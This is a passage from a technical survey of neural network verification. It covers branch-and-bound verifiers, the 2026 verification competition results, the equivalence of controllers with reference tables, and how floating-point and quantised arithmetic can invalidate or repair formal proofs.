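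- For each input, the network adds 1 if the input selects a node of the right colour. It does this with three-neuron spikes like the one that defeats finite testing in the first section.
- For each pair of inputs, the network adds 1 if their sum matches the sum of two connected nodes.

Each sum must identify a single edge, so the node numbers come from a Sidon set, in which no two pairs have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13 qualify, but 1, 2, 3 and 4 do not, because 1 + 4 = 2 + 3. The network's output reaches k + k(k − 1)/2 if the graph contains the clique, and otherwise stays at least 1 below that value.

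Accepting an approximate answer does not always avoid this difficulty. Froese and colleagues show that approximating a network's maximum to within any constant factor is also hard. Computing the network's exact Lipschitz constant is hard too. For their dense-sampling certificates, Alsmeier and colleagues instead used an upper bound, which is easier to compute but may be loose.

### What makes a practical instance hard

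A hardness proof concerns the worst network of each size, and these proofs use networks built from narrow spikes that encode a puzzle. A network trained to imitate a controller need not resemble them. On ACAS Xu, Reluplex needed far fewer nested splits than each network has neurons.

The number of unstable neurons is a better guide to the difficulty of a proof than the number of parameters. In the running example, both neurons are unstable on [−2, 2]. On [−0.5, 0.5], ReLU(x + 1) is always active and ReLU(x − 1) is always inactive, so f − u is 0.1x + 0.1 and its maximum is 0.15. A ReLU network of any size is affine on a region where no neuron is unstable, but widening the region makes more neurons unstable.

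A tool called ReluSplitter makes a network harder to verify by turning stable neurons into unstable ones, without changing the function or the property. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum z always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is always active and outputs z. The expression 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) has the same value, but both of its neurons are unstable. Li and Nguyen use such rewriting to make competition problems hard again once verifiers can solve them quickly.

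The results of the 2026 competition also show that the number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to what can be proved about it. The table gives the winner's results on six sets of problems.

| Problems | Parameters per network | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control certificates (Cersyve) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
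| Image generator | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Small image classifiers (CORA) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The image generators have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and the winner solved nearly all of their problems. The aircraft-parts networks have hundreds of inputs, but their robustness properties vary only 2 to 16 of them at a time. The comparison is rough because the time limits differ and because the CIFAR-100 set leaves out images that a simple method could already handle. The time limits averaged about 17 minutes per problem for the image generators and 30 seconds for the CORA classifiers.

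For equivalence, the tolerance matters too. *Geometric Path Enumeration* varied ε from 0.005 to 500 on the ACAS Xu pairs and found that proofs took longer as ε shrank. The similarity of the weights mattered even more for ReluDiff. Truncating the weights to 16 bits changes them by about 0.0001 on average, and ReluDiff is fast on those networks. In the retrained networks, the weights differed by about 0.48 on average, and ReluDiff ran out of time on tight tolerances even though the networks had the same shape.

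### Branch and bound on graphics processors

The winner of the competition, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound. Its main steps can be followed by hand if an engineer first merges the two functions of the running example into one network,

D(x) = f(x) − u(x) = 0.1·ReLU(x + 1) − 0.2·ReLU(x − 1)

The true maximum of D on [−2, 2] is 0.2. Suppose the claim to prove is that D never exceeds 0.21.

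On [−2, 2], x + 1 lies between −1 and 3, and x − 1 lies between −3 and 1, so both neurons are unstable.

A ReLU is unstable if the bounds l and m on its input z satisfy l < 0 < m. The verifier replaces each unstable ReLU with two lines, an upper bound of m(z − l)/(m − l) and a lower bound of αz, where the verifier can choose any slope α from 0 to 1.

**Working backwards from the output.** To find an upper limit on D, the verifier uses the upper line for a neuron with a positive weight and the lower line for one with a negative weight. This gives a single linear formula in the input:

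D(x) ≤ 0.075(x + 2) − 0.2α(x − 1)

The limit depends on the choice of α. With α = 0, the right-hand side reaches 0.3 at x = 2. With α = 0.375, it equals 0.225 at every x, which is the best possible value. In a large network each unstable neuron has its own α, and often several, so the verifier adjusts them all at once by gradient steps, much as training adjusts weights. Every choice of α gives a valid limit, so the verifier can stop at any time.

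**Branching.** The limit of 0.225 is still above 0.21, so the verifier picks an unstable neuron and considers its two states separately. If x + 1 is negative, the first neuron outputs 0 and D is at most 0. If x + 1 is positive, the neuron outputs exactly x + 1, and

D(x) ≤ 0.1(x + 1) − 0.2α(x − 1)

With α = 0.5, this is 0.2 for every x. Both cases are below 0.21, so the proof is complete.

The β in the tool's name is a multiplier that lets the verifier tighten a limit when a case excludes part of the input region. Suppose the verifier had split the second neuron instead. In the case where that neuron is inactive, D(x) ≤ 0.075x + 0.15, which reaches 0.3 at x = 2. But this case only includes inputs with x ≤ 1, where 1 − x is never negative, so the verifier can add β(1 − x) to the limit for any β ≥ 0. With β = 0.075, the limit falls from 0.3 to 0.225. That is still too high, and the verifier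 would have to split again, so a good choice of neuron can save a lot of work.

These steps are mostly matrix multiplications, which a graphics processor can do for many cases at once. The linear programs in older verifiers are harder to run in parallel. For small networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass its limits on the neurons to a MIP solver. When the network has few inputs, it can divide the input region instead of splitting neurons.

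A newer addition, Clip-and-Verify, removes the parts of a case that the limits have already proved. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes its developers' description. In the example, the limit with α = 0 is 0.075x + 0.15, which is at most 0.21 wherever x ≤ 0.8. The verifier can discard those inputs and start again on [0.8, 2]. The first neuron is always active there, so α = 0.5 gives a limit of 0.2 without any splits. The developers report that Clip-and-Verify more than halved both the problem size and the running time on neural Lyapunov functions.

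### The 2026 competition

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, and left 209 unsolved. Vibecheck, a new tool from Stony Brook University, came second with 3,108 solved.

The ACAS Xu set consists of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues chose in 2017. Four of them are checked on all 45 networks, and the set has 186 problems in total. Some problems originally took days to solve, and some runs never finished. Each problem now has a time limit of 116 seconds, and three tools solved all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

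Graphics processors account for only part of the improvement. The path enumeration tool nnenum also completed all 139 proofs, using 64 ordinary processors. Bound propagation needs branching to match this result. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for a counterexample and then computes linear bounds once per problem with optimised slopes, without branching. It proved 54 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties. On the CORA image classifiers, it completed 21 proofs and the winner completed 25, so branching adds little there within 30 seconds.

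The ten ACAS Xu properties concern the networks alone, so the results do not show that a tool could prove a network equivalent to its table in two minutes. Developers have also had nine years to tune their tools on these properties. The method of Damour and colleagues, which compares a network with its table, would have to check 36.8 million boxes to cover all speeds. Even at one second per box, this would take one machine over a year, but the boxes are independent, so many machines could share the work.

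### Checking a controller against a linear model

A set called LinearizeNN comes closer to the question of agreement with a reference. The reference is a collection of linear models, each valid in its own part of the input region and each with a margin. For every part, the verifier has to prove that

Ax + b + c₁ ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + c₂

where Ax + b is the local linear model and c₁ and c₂ are the lower and upper ends of the margin. If c₁ = −ε and c₂ = ε, this is ε-equivalence with a linear control law.

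The network steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. Verifying it for every possible image would involve too many inputs, so its designers put an image generator in front of it. The combined network has about 203,000 parameters but only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. There are 60 queries, with an average time limit of 15 minutes. A proof covers only the images the generator can produce, which may differ from what a real camera records.

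Researchers derived the linear models from the network to make the closed loop easier to analyse, so the models are not an independently certified controller. But a query for a certified linear law would have the same form, and four inputs is a typical number for such a controller.

### Stating equivalence in a standard format

Until recently, engineers could not express the LinearizeNN query directly in VNN-LIB, the competition's standard language for stating properties to verifiers. In version 1.0, a condition on the output could not depend on the input. The LinearizeNN designers therefore added connections that carry the input to the end of the network and a final layer that applies the linear model. A query could also involve only one network, so to check equivalence, engineers first had to merge the network and its reference, as with D(x) above.

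VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, allows several networks in one query and linear conditions that connect them. An engineer can now declare f and u separately, give both the same x, and ask for an input where their outputs differ by more than ε. It also has a formal grammar and typing rules, so different tools should interpret a query the same way. Every set in the main track of the 2026 competition was available in this format.

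The secondary track included sets that exist only in the new format. One of them, isomorphic_acasxu_2026, has 50 queries and 50 networks, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds. Its name suggests that it compares ACAS Xu networks of the same structure, but Ladner and colleagues had no description from its designers when they published the results. α,β-CROWN had the top score on all six sets in this track. The scores are relative to the best tool, so they do not show how many of the 50 ACAS Xu queries it solved.

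A standard format makes it easier to try many tools on the same equivalence problem, but a tool that treats the two networks separately will still produce loose bounds. PyRAT, which came third, relies on zonotopes that preserve the relations between the networks, much as VeryDiff does.

### Where verifiers still run out of time

The limits are clearer for image classifiers. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier had to prove that no small change to the pixels would alter a correct classification. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks. These unsolved tasks took about 35 days of computing time.

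| Images and largest change per pixel | Network | Accuracy | Correct and proved robust | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

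The 5% timeout rate is for networks that are unusually easy to verify. Their designers used certified training, which penalises a network during training if a verifier's bounds on its output are loose. This reduces accuracy, and the networks trained to withstand changes of 8/255 classify only 57% of images correctly. They cause fewer timeouts than those trained for 2/255, even though the region to verify is wider, probably because the stricter training leaves fewer neurons unstable.

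The same approach could help with a controller. An engineer training a network to imitate a reference could penalise loose bounds on the difference as well as the difference itself. The network might then follow the reference less closely, but the proof could finish.

The input regions in these tests are also tiny. Most people can't see a change of 2/255. A controller that reads five sensors has a much wider operating range in each variable but far fewer variables, and the results for ACAS Xu suggest that proofs over such a range are often feasible. Proofs of this kind could not cover the whole input range of a controller that works directly from camera images.

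### Enumerating every input

When a network has only a few inputs, engineers can round them and run the network on every combination of rounded values. Jia and Rinard (2021) proposed this for the ACAS Xu networks in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*. Bak and Tran also used this method, as did Christensen and colleagues.

If input i ranges from aᵢ to bᵢ in steps of qᵢ, it has about kᵢ = (bᵢ − aᵢ)/qᵢ values. For m networks with d inputs each, the total time is about

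T = t × m × k₁ × k₂ × … × k_d

where t is the time to evaluate one network and check the result. The depth and width of the network affect only t. The formula contains no exponential in the number of neurons, but it is exponential in the number of inputs.

For their safety proof of the ACAS Xu networks, Bak and Tran rounded distance to 250 feet, angles to 1.5 degrees and speeds to 50 feet per second. Over the networks' full input range, this rounding gives about 243 distances, 240 values for each of the two angles, and 22 and 24 values for the two speeds. That is 7.4 billion inputs per network and 333 billion for all 45. Evaluating the networks on all of them would take one processor core about six days at the 1.6 microseconds per evaluation that Boniol and colleagues measured. Comparing every result with the lookup table would take about 16 months on one core, or four days on 128 cores,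 at the 123 microseconds they measured per lookup.

It is therefore feasible to check top-1 equivalence exhaustively over the whole operating range, provided the aircraft does round its inputs. The existing networks are known to disagree with their tables, so they would fail, but the check would list every disagreement.

Small changes to a problem can make it too large to enumerate. With five inputs, halving every step size multiplies the work by 32, and adding a sixth input with 100 values multiplies it by 100. An image with 3,072 inputs has about 10²¹⁴⁷ combinations even if each input can take only five values. Branch and bound can handle some problems of that size because one bound may cover an enormous number of inputs.

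### Language models

Networks that process language are much harder to verify than controllers. Most are transformers, which multiply values computed from the input by one another and pass them through softmax functions, so they are not linear even when the state of every ReLU is fixed. α,β-CROWN can bound these operations too, and it branches on them by splitting their input ranges.

The competition's two transformers classify images. One has two layers and the other has three, and each has about 70,000 parameters, whereas large language models have billions. To make verification easier, the competition networks' designers replaced layer normalisation, a usual transformer component, with a simpler one. Each query allows every pixel to change by at most 1/255.

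The competition's only language problems are in a set called safeNLP. A model named Sentence-BERT first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the set's designers reduce to 30. A classifier with a single layer of 128 ReLUs then decides, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The designers rephrase a sentence in many ways and draw the smallest box around the resulting points. The verifier must then prove that the classifier gives the same answer throughout the box. There are 1,080 such queries, each with a 20-second limit. The proof covers the classifier but not Sentence-BERT, so a new paraphrase is covered only if its point falls inside the box.

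In 2026, Duong, Le and Nguyen, from the group behind the tool NeuralSAT, presented *ZonoGPT* as a step towards verifying large GPT models with zonotopes. Other work accepts a weaker guarantee in order to handle large networks. The tool NNV includes a statistical method that scales to larger networks and inputs than its exact methods, but the results hold only with a stated probability, as do those from the sampled runs of Hertneck and colleagues.

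It is also unclear what reference a language model would be checked against. A collision avoidance network has a table that specifies the right answer for every state, but no comparable table exists for open-ended conversation, so a proof would have to concern some narrower property.

### Whether proofs could cover general AI systems

Some researchers nevertheless want to base the safety of much more capable AI systems on proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes an approach with three parts: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that certifies that the system meets the specification within the model. The closed-loop proofs for aircraft and cars have the same structure, with a few equations of motion as the model and a minimum distance as the specification.

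Critics doubt that the structure can be extended so far. Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof holds only for a model, and that nobody has models of people, societies or living cells accurate enough to support strong guarantees about real events. An incorrect plant factor would weaken the proof in the running example in the same way. An engineer can measure that factor, but could hardly list everything that a general AI system might affect.

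Network size is a lesser obstacle because the proof does not have to cover the most capable system directly. That system could propose a smaller controller, or a plan with a proof, and a simple program could check the proposal before anyone uses it. A shield works similarly.

Proponents also expect AI to do much of the work of modelling and proving. Vibecheck is some evidence for this. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it solved only 56 fewer problems in the main track than α,β-CROWN, which draws on years of research. But Vibecheck answers queries that people have already written precisely, and Dickson's objection is about the work of writing them that way.

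## Whether a proof over real numbers holds for the network that runs

A network's weights define a function on the real numbers, and nearly every proof described so far is about that function. The onboard computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after almost every operation, so its outputs differ slightly from that function's outputs. How much this matters depends on the margin of the proof and the number of digits. Some claims are hard to settle even over the real numbers.

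### What an algorithm can settle over the reals

If the network uses only ReLU activations and the reference is piecewise linear, the claim can be expressed in linear arithmetic, and a complete verifier can always decide whether it is true, given enough time.

A polynomial reference also requires multiplying variables together. Suppose the reference on [−1, 1] is −x + 0.1x³. The network f of the running example equals 0.1 − 0.9x there, so the difference is 0.1 + 0.1x − 0.1x³. Its maximum is about 0.138, near x = 0.58, so checking the ends of the interval is no longer enough. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement built from addition, multiplication and comparison of real numbers. ReLUs can be written in these terms, so an algorithm can always decide whether a ReLU network agrees with a polynomial to within a given tolerance. This is easy with one input,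 but the time that general procedures need can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables.

Many networks use the sigmoid, exp(x)/(exp(x) + 1), or the similar function tanh instead of the ReLU, and both contain the exponential function. Tarski asked whether an algorithm could decide every statement about real numbers once exp is allowed, and the question has been open since the 1950s.

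Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, prove that the verification problem is equivalent to Tarski's. Their networks may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a less common activation, NLReLU(z) = ln(ReLU(z) + 1). An algorithm for Tarski's problem would settle every query about such networks, because one can replace each activation by its formula. The converse is more surprising, since a network only multiplies variables by constants. NLReLU supplies what is missing. For a, b and c of at least 1, the condition

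NLReLU(c − 1) = NLReLU(a − 1) + NLReLU(b − 1)

means that ln c = ln a + ln b, so it forces c = ab. Likewise, NLReLU(y − 1) = x forces y = exp(x) for any positive x. Queries about networks can therefore express both multiplication and the exponential function.

Particular cases can still be answered. *Verisig* (2018) proves that the problem is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, under mild conditions on the weights. For deeper networks with smooth activations, Isac and colleagues knew of no algorithm guaranteed to finish with a correct answer.

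### Accepting a small error in the answer

The usual compromise is to let the solver err by a small amount δ, in one direction only. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, define a δ-complete procedure. Given a formula and a positive rational number δ, it returns one of two answers:

- the formula has no solution
- the δ-weakening of the formula, in which every constraint may be off by up to δ, has a solution

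They prove that, when the variables have bounded ranges, such procedures exist for a wide class of functions that includes exp and the solutions of many differential equations.

If the solver answers "no solution" to an agreement query, the two functions agree to within ε, and δ does not loosen that bound. If it reports a solution instead, the disagreement may be a false alarm.

For example, suppose a one-neuron network computes −tanh(x), and the reference is still the clipped controller u on [−2, 2]. They differ most at x = ±1, by 1 − tanh(1) ≈ 0.238. With δ = 0.01, the solver behaves as follows.

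| ε | Inputs that differ by more than ε | Inputs that differ by more than ε − δ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | none | none | no solution: agreement proved |
| 0.24 | none | some, near ±1 | either |
| 0.2 | some | some | weakened formula has a solution |

At ε = 0.24 the claim is true, but the solver may still fail to prove it. With a smaller δ the solver would prove it, but would usually take longer. In a query about a large network, the equation for each neuron also only has to hold to within δ, so a reported solution may not match any actual output of the network. Running both functions on the reported input shows whether they actually differ.

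*Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) presents dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas over the reals that is based on this idea. *Verisig* gives the same kind of guarantee for deep sigmoid networks by rewriting the network as a hybrid system, which combines discrete steps with differential equations.

Allowing a tolerance also changes the complexity. Isac and colleagues show that one can reduce any query in linear arithmetic, including whether two networks agree, to finding the largest output of a single network. Earlier work had shown that computing this output to within a tolerance is NP-complete, for smooth activations as well as ReLUs. Verifying a network with smooth activations may have no algorithm if the answer must be exact, but with a tolerance it is NP-complete, as is verifying a ReLU network.

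### What rounding does to a sum

A 64-bit floating-point number (float64) keeps 53 binary digits. The number 2⁵³ + 1 needs 54, so the computer rounds it to 2⁵³. As a result,

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

The order of the operations changes the answer, although it would not over the reals. Numbers this large rarely occur in a trained network, but every neuron sums many products, and the same effect occurs in those sums on a much smaller scale.

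The person who deploys a network often does not control the order in which it adds numbers. Software libraries split long sums in different ways, and graphics processors add the parts in whatever order they finish. *TAO* (2025) lists three sources of variation in deployed systems: sums whose result depends on the order of addition, the merging of several operations into one, and scheduling. The same network can therefore give different outputs for the same input on two machines, or in two runs on one machine.

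Rounding a weight can be enough to invalidate a proof with no margin. The claim that f stays within 0.2 of the clipped controller is true over the reals, since the largest difference is exactly 0.2, at x = 1. A 32-bit number (float32) keeps only 24 binary digits, so the weight 0.9 is stored as about 0.89999998. At x = 1, the deployed network then outputs about −0.79999995 instead of −0.8. It differs from the reference by about 0.20000005, so the claim is false. A verifier can avoid this error by reading the stored weights, but it must still account for rounding in the sums and products.

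### Adding the rounding error to ε

The repair is simple if one can bound the rounding error. Let f̂ be the function that the computer actually evaluates, and suppose |f̂(x) − f(x)| ≤ ρ for every x in the input region. If f is within ε of the reference u, then

|f̂(x) − u(x)| ≤ ε + ρ

If the reference also runs in rounded arithmetic, its error bound is added to the right-hand side. To guarantee a tolerance of 0.2 after deployment, the engineer must prove a tolerance of 0.2 − ρ over the reals.

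In the running example, we can work out ρ by counting roundings. In a format with p binary digits, each rounding changes a result by at most a fraction 2⁻ᵖ of its value, as long as the numbers are neither too large nor too close to zero for the format. Each term of f is rounded at most five times: once when the computer stores the weight, once when it adds x and the constant, once when it multiplies, and twice when it adds up the terms. The absolute values of the three terms add up to at most 1 + 2.7 + 0.8 = 4.5, so the error is at most about 5 × 4.5 × 2⁻ᵖ, whatever order the computer adds the terms in.

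| Format | Binary digits | ρ for f on [−2, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| float16 | 11 | 0.011 |
| float32 | 24 | 0.0000013 |
| float64 | 53 | 0.0000000000000025 |

The clipped controller only compares x with two limits and changes its sign, so it has no rounding error. In float32, the network's output is within 0.2000013 of the controller's. The correction for rounding is negligible compared with the tolerance of 0.6 in the section on robust control.

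Top-1 equivalence is harder to repair. If rounding can move each score by up to ρ, a proof carries over to the deployed network only where the best score leads by more than 2ρ, by the 2ε rule from the first section. The engineer has to leave out near-ties or allow either action there. The box method of Damour and colleagues already allows either action in boxes where the table gives both, but it still needs the 2ρ margin for every other action.

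Proofs of convergence have a similar gap. Close to the target, the required decrease in the Lyapunov function becomes arbitrarily small, but the rounding error of a network with constant terms generally does not. The proof then shows only that the system reaches a small neighbourhood of the target.

### Evidence from deliberate searches

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested whether such failures occur in practice. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier that passes mixed-integer programs to Gurobi, to check whether any small change to the pixels could alter a network's classification of handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 photographs. They took 32 images from each set and ran the networks with five implementations of the same layer, two for CPUs and three for GPUs.

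Jia and Rinard found an image that contradicted the verifier's claim in 82 of the 320 cases, 16 of them with digits and 66 with photographs. One implementation that uses a faster but less accurate method of computing the layer accounted for 32 of the failures, while the least affected implementation accounted for eight. Because Jia and Rinard searched for inputs on which the claim would fail, 82 in 320 is not a failure rate for ordinary images.

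Jia and Rinard also tested CROWN, an incomplete verifier and an ancestor of α,β-CROWN. Its bounds are looser, so it could not prove robustness for any of the digit images on which MIPVerify's claims were most fragile, and therefore made no false claims about them. But when they were free to choose the network as well as the input, they got a false proof from CROWN too.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, asked the same question about a certifier with even more slack. That certifier multiplies a network's Lipschitz constant by the size of the permitted input change and checks that the result is less than the margin between the top two classes. It computes in exact fractions, and its developers have formally verified it, so only the network's rounding could make its answers wrong.

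Murray found false certificates for three ordinarily trained float32 networks, but only for changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. The search found none for changes of 0.141 to 0.3, the sizes that the certificates normally cover. In float16, false certificates appeared for changes of up to about 0.009.

The result was different for networks with weights chosen to mislead the certifier. They were almost as accurate as the originals. At the normal sizes, Murray refuted the certificates of 24, 204 and 370 test images, or 0.25%, 2.5% and 7.9% of those certified. The true numbers may be higher because the search could miss cases. The certifier treats the original and manipulated networks almost identically because they are almost the same function over the reals.

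### When a counterexample is only just outside the limit

Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to judge, as the organisers of the verifier competition found. In earlier years they accepted a counterexample if it broke the limits of the query by no more than a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance changes the problem. For example, the claim that f − u never exceeds 0.15 on [−2, 0.5] is true over the reals, but at x = 0.50001, just outside the interval, the difference is 0.150001. If the organisers allow a small error in the input, one tool can correctly prove the claim while another returns an accepted counterexample.

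In 2026 the organisers changed the rule. The input must now lie exactly within its limits. They run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks, and classify the result:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that claimed a proof loses points.
- If the output violates it only when they allow an absolute error of 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but its answer doesn't count against a tool that claimed a proof.

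For example, suppose the claim is that f − u never exceeds 0.20005, and a tool returns x = 1 as a counterexample. The difference at x = 1 is about 0.2, so the claim holds there by only about 0.00005. The counterexample falls within the tolerance, and another tool that proved the claim keeps its points.

The tolerance is 500 times smaller than the ε of 0.05 used for the ACAS Xu equivalence tests, so it should rarely affect their verdicts. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a compromise. The reference program also rounds, and using another version or another processor might change the verdict very close to the limit.

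### Rounding outwards

A verifier that computes bounds makes rounding errors of its own. The standard remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the exact result lies between them. In *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025) describe this mode in their tool. It runs only on CPUs, and users can turn it off to save time. Competitors such as α,β-CROWN get much of their speed from GPUs. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot see a significant gap between the theoretical soundness of most leading verifiers and their implementations.

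Lemesle and colleagues claim soundness for real arithmetic, which does not guarantee soundness for the deployed network. Suppose a neuron adds 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³. A verifier that cancels the large numbers before adding 1 gets the interval [1, 1], which is correct over the reals. A deployed network that adds them in the order given rounds 2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³ and outputs 0, which is outside the interval. A verifier that used the same order and rounded outward would get [0, 2], which contains both results.

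Outward rounding therefore covers the deployed network only if the verifier uses the same operations in the same order, or widens its bounds enough to cover every order. According to Jia and Rinard, some incomplete verifiers keep such bounds, but computing a layer with a faster algorithm or on a chip with lower-precision arithmetic can invalidate the bounds. They recommend that developers state which implementations a proof covers.

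### Rounding inside a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer program can include the network's rounding. The engineer adds an error variable e to each neuron's weighted sum, with −ρ ≤ e ≤ ρ, where ρ is the largest possible rounding error of that sum. The constraints remain linear, and the proof covers every order of addition. For a neuron with 50 inputs in float32, ρ is about three millionths of the sum of the terms' absolute values.

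Rounding in the solver is a separate problem, because Gurobi computes in float64. Jia and Rinard argue that proving slightly more than necessary, such as robustness to changes of 0.1 when 0.09999 is enough, does not provide a guarantee, because nobody has bounded the solver's error. They note that MIPVerify has sometimes returned "not a number" on networks with many weights removed.

They discuss two stricter options:

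- **Exact fractions.** The solver computes with fractions and never rounds. Jia and Rinard expect this to be too slow for large networks. Every step that prepares the program would also have to be exact, and the result would hold only for a network that runs in exact arithmetic.
- **Directed rounding.** The solver rounds so that its bound on the disagreement can only be too high. This costs less computation, but the bounds depend on how the deployed network computes its sums.

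### An error term for Lipschitz certificates

Murray repairs the Lipschitz certificate in the way that ρ repairs ε. Let m be the margin between the chosen class and another class at input x, L the Lipschitz constant of that margin and r the largest permitted change. The ordinary certificate requires m > Lr. The new one requires

m − Lr − E₁ − E₂ > 0

where E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at x, and E₂ bounds it at every input within r of x. The certificate needs both terms because L describes only the real function. In rounded arithmetic, two inputs that are almost equal can give outputs a fixed distance apart, so no Lipschitz constant exists.

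To compute the error terms, the certifier works forwards through the network. If D is a bound on the error after one layer, the bound after the next is

αD + β

where α is roughly the largest factor by which the layer can stretch its input, and β is the new rounding error that the layer adds. If every layer can triple its input, an error in the first of six layers may be 243 times larger at the end. The certifier also has to confirm at each layer that no number grows too large for the format.

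The table shows the percentage of test inputs that the method certified for float32 networks. The results in the last column also use measurements from running each network in float64 before deployment.

| Task | Ignoring rounding | With error terms | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.7 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| Clothing | 83.7 | 82.2 | 83.0 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.1 | 18.9 | 33.0 |
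| Particle physics | 82.9 | 76.8 | 81.6 |
| Characters, 62 classes | 86.2 | 85.0 | 85.7 |
| Characters, 47 classes | 77.8 | 74.1 | 76.2 |

Each certificate takes a few milliseconds, after seconds to minutes of preparation per network. The method rejected every false certificate from Murray's earlier searches.

The loss is far larger for the photographs than for the other tasks, even though one of the character networks has the same architecture. The two tasks differ in the size of the input relative to the permitted change, which is 207 for the photographs and 35 for those characters. This matters because rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers in the network, while the allowance Lr grows only with the permitted change.

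In float16, the method certifies nothing. It also excludes sigmoid and tanh, because the computer rounds when it evaluates them. These limitations come from having to prove a bound, and the actual rounding errors may be much smaller. Murray believes ERAN is the only other public tool that accounts for rounding in networks of this size. Its GPU version does worse than this method, certifying almost nothing on four of the five image networks in its standard float32 mode.

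Murray's certificates cover one network near one input, not agreement with a reference. But the bound on rounding error is the ρ that an equivalence proof needs, and the same calculation would work for a controller. The dense-sampling certificates of Alsmeier and colleagues also need this bound, because they rely on a Lipschitz constant for the network.

### Networks that compute with integers

Many devices save memory and energy by running quantised networks, whose weights and intermediate values are integers of a few bits instead of floating-point numbers. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić mention in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) that Tesla designed its Autopilot Hardware 3.0 mainly to run 8-bit networks.

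With so few digits, the difference from the real function is no longer tiny. Suppose an engineer stores the weights of f in steps of 1/16, so that 0.9 becomes 0.875 and 0.8 becomes 0.8125. The largest difference from the clipped controller rises from 0.2 to 0.25, so a proof for ε = 0.2 does not apply to the quantised network. ReluDiff's tests with 16-bit weights cover the error from rounding weights, but the tool treats both networks as functions over the reals, so its proofs do not cover rounding during the computation.

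Integer arithmetic has one great advantage for verification: addition is exact as long as no number overflows, so the order does not matter. A layer of a quantised network performs three steps that a solver can follow bit by bit:

1. Multiply the integer inputs by the integer weights and add them up.
2. Divide by a power of two and round.
3. Replace negative results by 0 and results above a fixed limit by that limit.

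An SMT solver for bit-vectors, which are fixed-length strings of 0s and 1s, can represent these three steps exactly. A proof then holds for the network that runs if the hardware follows the same steps.

Accounting for rounding makes verification harder. Rounding turns each ReLU into a staircase whose number of steps grows exponentially with the number of bits, so the linear programs behind most verifiers no longer help. Henzinger and colleagues prove that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard when the property may combine the output bits freely. PSPACE contains NP and is probably larger, so this problem is probably harder than verifying a ReLU network over the reals.

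They sped up the solver by working out in advance which values are fixed, using as few bits as possible for each variable and removing redundant calculations. Together these steps made it up to three orders of magnitude faster than earlier tools. In *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, Mistry, Saha and Biswas translate the same bit-level behaviour into a mixed-integer program, for processors that support only integer arithmetic.

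A controller with few inputs may not need a solver, because engineers can enumerate every combination of input values, as in the previous section. Five 8-bit inputs have about 1.1 trillion combinations. One processor core would take about 20 days to run them all through a network as fast as an ACAS Xu network.

Jia and Rinard suggest a way to get exact results without integer hardware. If all activations are multiples of s₀ and all weights are multiples of s₁, every exact sum is a multiple of s₀s₁. As long as the rounding error is less than half of s₀s₁, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value. Different processors then give identical results, and the engineer only needs a rough bound on their rounding errors.

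### One-bit networks and SAT

Binarised networks take quantisation to its limit, with weights and activations that are all +1 or −1. A neuron then only counts votes, which a SAT solver can handle without any arithmetic theory. Suppose a neuron has inputs p, q and r with weights +1, +1 and −1, and outputs +1 if the weighted sum is positive. Writing "true" for +1, the neuron is true exactly when at least two of p, q and "not r" are true:

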